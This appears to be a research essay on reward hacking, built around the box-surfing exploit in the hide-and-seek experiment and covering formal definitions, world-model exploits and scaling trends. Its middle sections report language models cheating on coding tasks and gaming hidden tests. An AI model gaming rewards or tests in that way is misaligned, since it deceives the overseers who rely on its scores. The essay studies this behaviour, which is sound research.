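Box surfing also affects what the experiment is evidence for. Baker and colleagues argue that competition can produce skills relevant to people. People build shelters and use ramps, but they cannot ride a crate across a floor by pushing on their own bodies. The last stage, in which hiders lock every box, is a response to surfing. Only the first four stages are therefore good evidence for human-relevant skills, but all six are evidence that opponents push each other towards new strategies, because a seeker on a sliding box threatens a fort however it got there.

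"Tool use" and "exploit" are therefore compatible descriptions. A seeker uses the box as a tool, by a means that the designers didn't intend.

Dharna and colleagues sometimes classify a case by how the researchers fixed it. They count the StarCraft agents that left the area under their control as an environment exploit because the researchers changed the boundary, and they write that a penalty would have made it reward hacking. The label therefore depends on a decision made after the behaviour appeared. This method also can't be used to classify surfing, because Baker and colleagues report no fix for it.

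### Inferring intentions from a written reward

A strategy shows what a reward permits in a particular world, but inferring what the designers wanted takes a further step. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence of the designer's wishes. In their example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it. Leaving lava out of the reward isn't evidence that she doesn't mind it, because a reward that forbade lava would have produced the same driving in the lava-free world she had in mind.

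They assume that the probability of a designer choosing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β · V),

where V is how well the resulting behaviour serves the designer's true wishes in the training world, and β is how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

Suppose the designers of hide-and-seek wanted hiders to stay hidden either anywhere or only inside the arena, and an observer considers both equally likely. The designers wrote a reward without a boundary penalty. If they pictured a closed arena that hiders could not leave, a penalty would have made no difference, so its absence leaves the odds even.

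If the designers were picturing an endless plain and wanted hiders to stay inside the arena, leaving out the penalty would be a mistake. Suppose the reward is worth 100 to them with the penalty and 0 without it, and β is 0.03. They would then leave it out about 5% of the time, compared with 50% if they didn't care where the hiders went. An observer who sees no penalty should now be 91% sure that they didn't care. What the observer can conclude from the written reward therefore depends on the world the designers had in mind.

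Inverse reward design assumes that designers choose a reward that works in the training world. That assumption fails for hide-and-seek, because agents found the exploits during training and OpenAI had not known that its environment supported some of the strategies. An observer would have to reconstruct the arena that the designers imagined, and could use their repairs as evidence. They penalised leaving the arena but not box surfing, which suggests that they objected more to leaving, though they may just have noticed surfing too late to change the experiment.

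*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training against a set of plausible rewards instead of one written reward. In the example, a hider trained to do well under both possible wishes would build a fort, because running away fails one of them.

### When a reward counts as hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a written reward with a true one. Let J₁(π) be the score of policy π under the written reward and J₂(π) its score under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

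J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If a hider earns +100 by building a fort and +144 by running endlessly, but the designers value these policies at 100 and 0, the policy with the higher reward is the one the designers value less.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate how demanding the definition is with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the written reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, no plan scores higher than another under the written reward and lower under the true one. Such reversals become possible if the robot can decide at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on average under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under the written reward and 1 under the true one.

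"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves a general result for worlds with finitely many states and actions. It calls two rewards hackable if switching policies can raise one while lowering the other. If policies can include chance, as they do in hide-and-seek, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

Calling a reward hackable in this sense therefore conveys very little, since almost every imperfect reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition includes behaviour that training would hardly ever find, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change and gets no reward for it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability doesn't show whether the resulting policy does harm.

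*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical threshold. The written reward must correlate with the true one in the behaviour of a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when training on the written reward produces a policy worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the 2022 definition. By this standard, endless running is hacking if the base policy builds forts and the designers wanted hiders to stay inside. Whether surfing qualifies depends on how much the designers valued a fair contest, which the written reward leaves out.

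These definitions compare two rewards in one world, while *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares two worlds under the same reward. A simulated world is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another there but lower in the true world. Dharna and colleagues give an example from Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which doesn't work in the real game. Surfing fits the same definition if agents in the true world need something to push against.

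The paper proves that any exploit of a wrong world can be restated as reward hacking, but not the reverse. For example, if one reward gives points for pressing a red button and another for pressing a blue one, no change to the physics can reverse which policy scores better. This helps explain why faulty rewards and faulty worlds are hard to distinguish. In theory, a designer can always attribute the fault to the reward, even when it would be better to fix the world. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists the exploitation of environment bugs as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

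The 2026 paper also calculates how accurate a simulated world must be to rule out large reversals. In an endless game with rewards between −1 and +1 and the discount used in hide-and-seek, the ranking of two policies can reverse by up to about 48 points out of a possible 1,000, even if the probabilities of what happens next are never wrong by more than one in 10,000. If a single rule is completely wrong in one situation, the limit rises to 998 points. Testing a simulator's average accuracy would therefore offer little protection against exploits like surfing.

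### Whether more capable agents exploit more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each and measured the true reward separately. In five cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the decline was sudden.

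In one case, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, while large ones stopped it on the ramp. Suppose merging slows the 20 cars on the highway from 30 to 28 metres per second, and the merging car also travels at 28. The average is then 28. If the car stays stopped on the ramp, the other 20 stay at 30 and the average is 28.6, but the stopped car never completes its journey.

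The researchers made these rewards flawed on purpose, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The sudden declines are more informative because they show that good behaviour in a small agent may not carry over to a larger one.

Later work on language models gives a mixed picture.

- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports cheating on coding tasks in 8% of cases for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45–50% for models with 7 to 8 billion.
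- *SpecBench* (2026) finds the opposite trend among coding agents. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though no gap reached zero.
- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds less hacking in larger models, but the largest still hacked in 11.9% of cases under the better reward and clean data.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) finds no significant overall trend over time, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

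Greater capability probably makes exploits easier to find, but it also makes honest solutions easier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this explanation, since most of the models it tested cheated more as tasks became harder. Hide-and-seek is also consistent with it, because the seekers learned to surf after the hiders had made ordinary ramp use much harder. The studies also differ in that Pan and colleagues trained every agent on the flawed reward, whereas several of the later studies tested finished models, whose developers may have trained them not to cheat.

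### Why a search without exploits proves little

If 30 training runs produce no exploit, the true share of runs that would produce one could still be almost 10%. That limit applies only to agents of the same ability, trained for as long in the same world. Surfing appeared late in training, so shorter runs could have missed it.

A good defence can also hide an exploit. Once the hiders lock every box, seekers have few chances to surf, so someone who watched only the final games might see no surfing. The movement rule would still allow it, and surfing could return if the hiders stopped locking the boxes.

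Agreement between the written and true rewards in ordinary play is only weak evidence that training on the written reward will improve the true one. Pan and colleagues found that the two were usually positively correlated, even where training had lowered the true reward. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

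When a search finds no exploit, the reward may be sound, or the search may have missed one. The result is better evidence that the reward is sound if the same search has found exploits that researchers planted, such as a gap in a wall.

### Whose goal a strategy serves

When hiders build a fort together, the goal could belong to the team, to each hider or to the training process. The hiders look like a team with a plan, and the team reward supports that description because it depends on all the hiders and is the same for each. However, each hider chooses its actions from its own observations and memory, and those observations don't include the reward. Only the training process uses the reward, and it also uses a critic that sees the whole arena.

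Two results from Baker and colleagues count against attributing the six strategies to the team as a whole. All six appeared when each side had only one agent, so none of them requires a group. They also appeared when every agent had its own network, so none requires a shared network, although training without one took more experience.

The evidence that hiders have a team goal is stronger when they coordinate. When two hiders push the seekers into a corner, a third follows at a distance. Once the two have finished, it closes off the corner with a box without trapping them inside. This could be a joint plan, or three habits that fit together because the hiders trained together. Researchers could test this by replacing one hider with another from a separate training run. If the remaining two adjusted to the newcomer, they would have to be responding to what it did.

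The reward rule offers a way to tell whether a hider has learned a team goal or an individual one. While a seeker can see any hider, all the hiders lose a point per step, including those out of sight. A hidden hider therefore loses no additional points on that step if it comes out to drag a box in front of an exposed teammate. It should do so if it pursues the team's score, but stay where it is if it has only learned to keep itself out of sight.

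To separate an agent's goal from the effects of training, researchers need a network that has stopped learning. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* summarises a test by Di Langosco and colleagues, which compares how well a policy with a goal and a policy without one explain the recorded behaviour. Researchers could leave a fort's door open and put a loose box beside a locked ramp. A seeker trying to see the hiders should walk through the door, while one repeating a routine may fetch the box.

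The evidence on whether the agents have goals of their own is mixed. When agents trained with two ramps and up to three hiders played with up to four ramps or six hiders, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, which suggests something more flexible than a fixed routine. But practice at building forts didn't help agents learn to build a shelter around a cylinder. For now, it is safest to attribute the goal of maximising reward to the training process. A hider or seeker has a goal of its own only to the extent that it finds another way when its usual method fails.

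The gathering robots studied by Gauci, Chen and colleagues are an easier case. Each robot is controlled by four numbers and has no memory, so it cannot represent a cluster, and a robot left alone drives in circles. Yet the group gathers from many starting positions. Under the goal-directedness test, gathering would therefore count as a goal of the swarm and not of its members. Similarly, the three robots studied by Quinn, Smith and colleagues ran identical controllers, but two of them stopped travelling when the third was gone, so no single robot contained the whole strategy.

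Evolutionary experiments have also varied whose success determines selection. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues found that selection on colonies of similar robots favoured useful signals, while selection on unrelated individuals favoured deceptive ones. An equivalent experiment in hide-and-seek would reward each hider only for its own concealment and leave everything else the same. If hiders began shutting each other out of forts, this would show that their cooperation depended on the team reward.

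Identical controllers might not preserve cooperation in that experiment the way they can in a robot swarm. When an evolutionary algorithm scores a controller by the total success of all the robots running it, helping raises the score whenever the others gain more than the helper loses. Reinforcement learning with individual rewards credits an action only with the rewards received by the agent that took it. A hider that gave up its box to save a teammate would become less likely to do so again, even though both had identical network weights.
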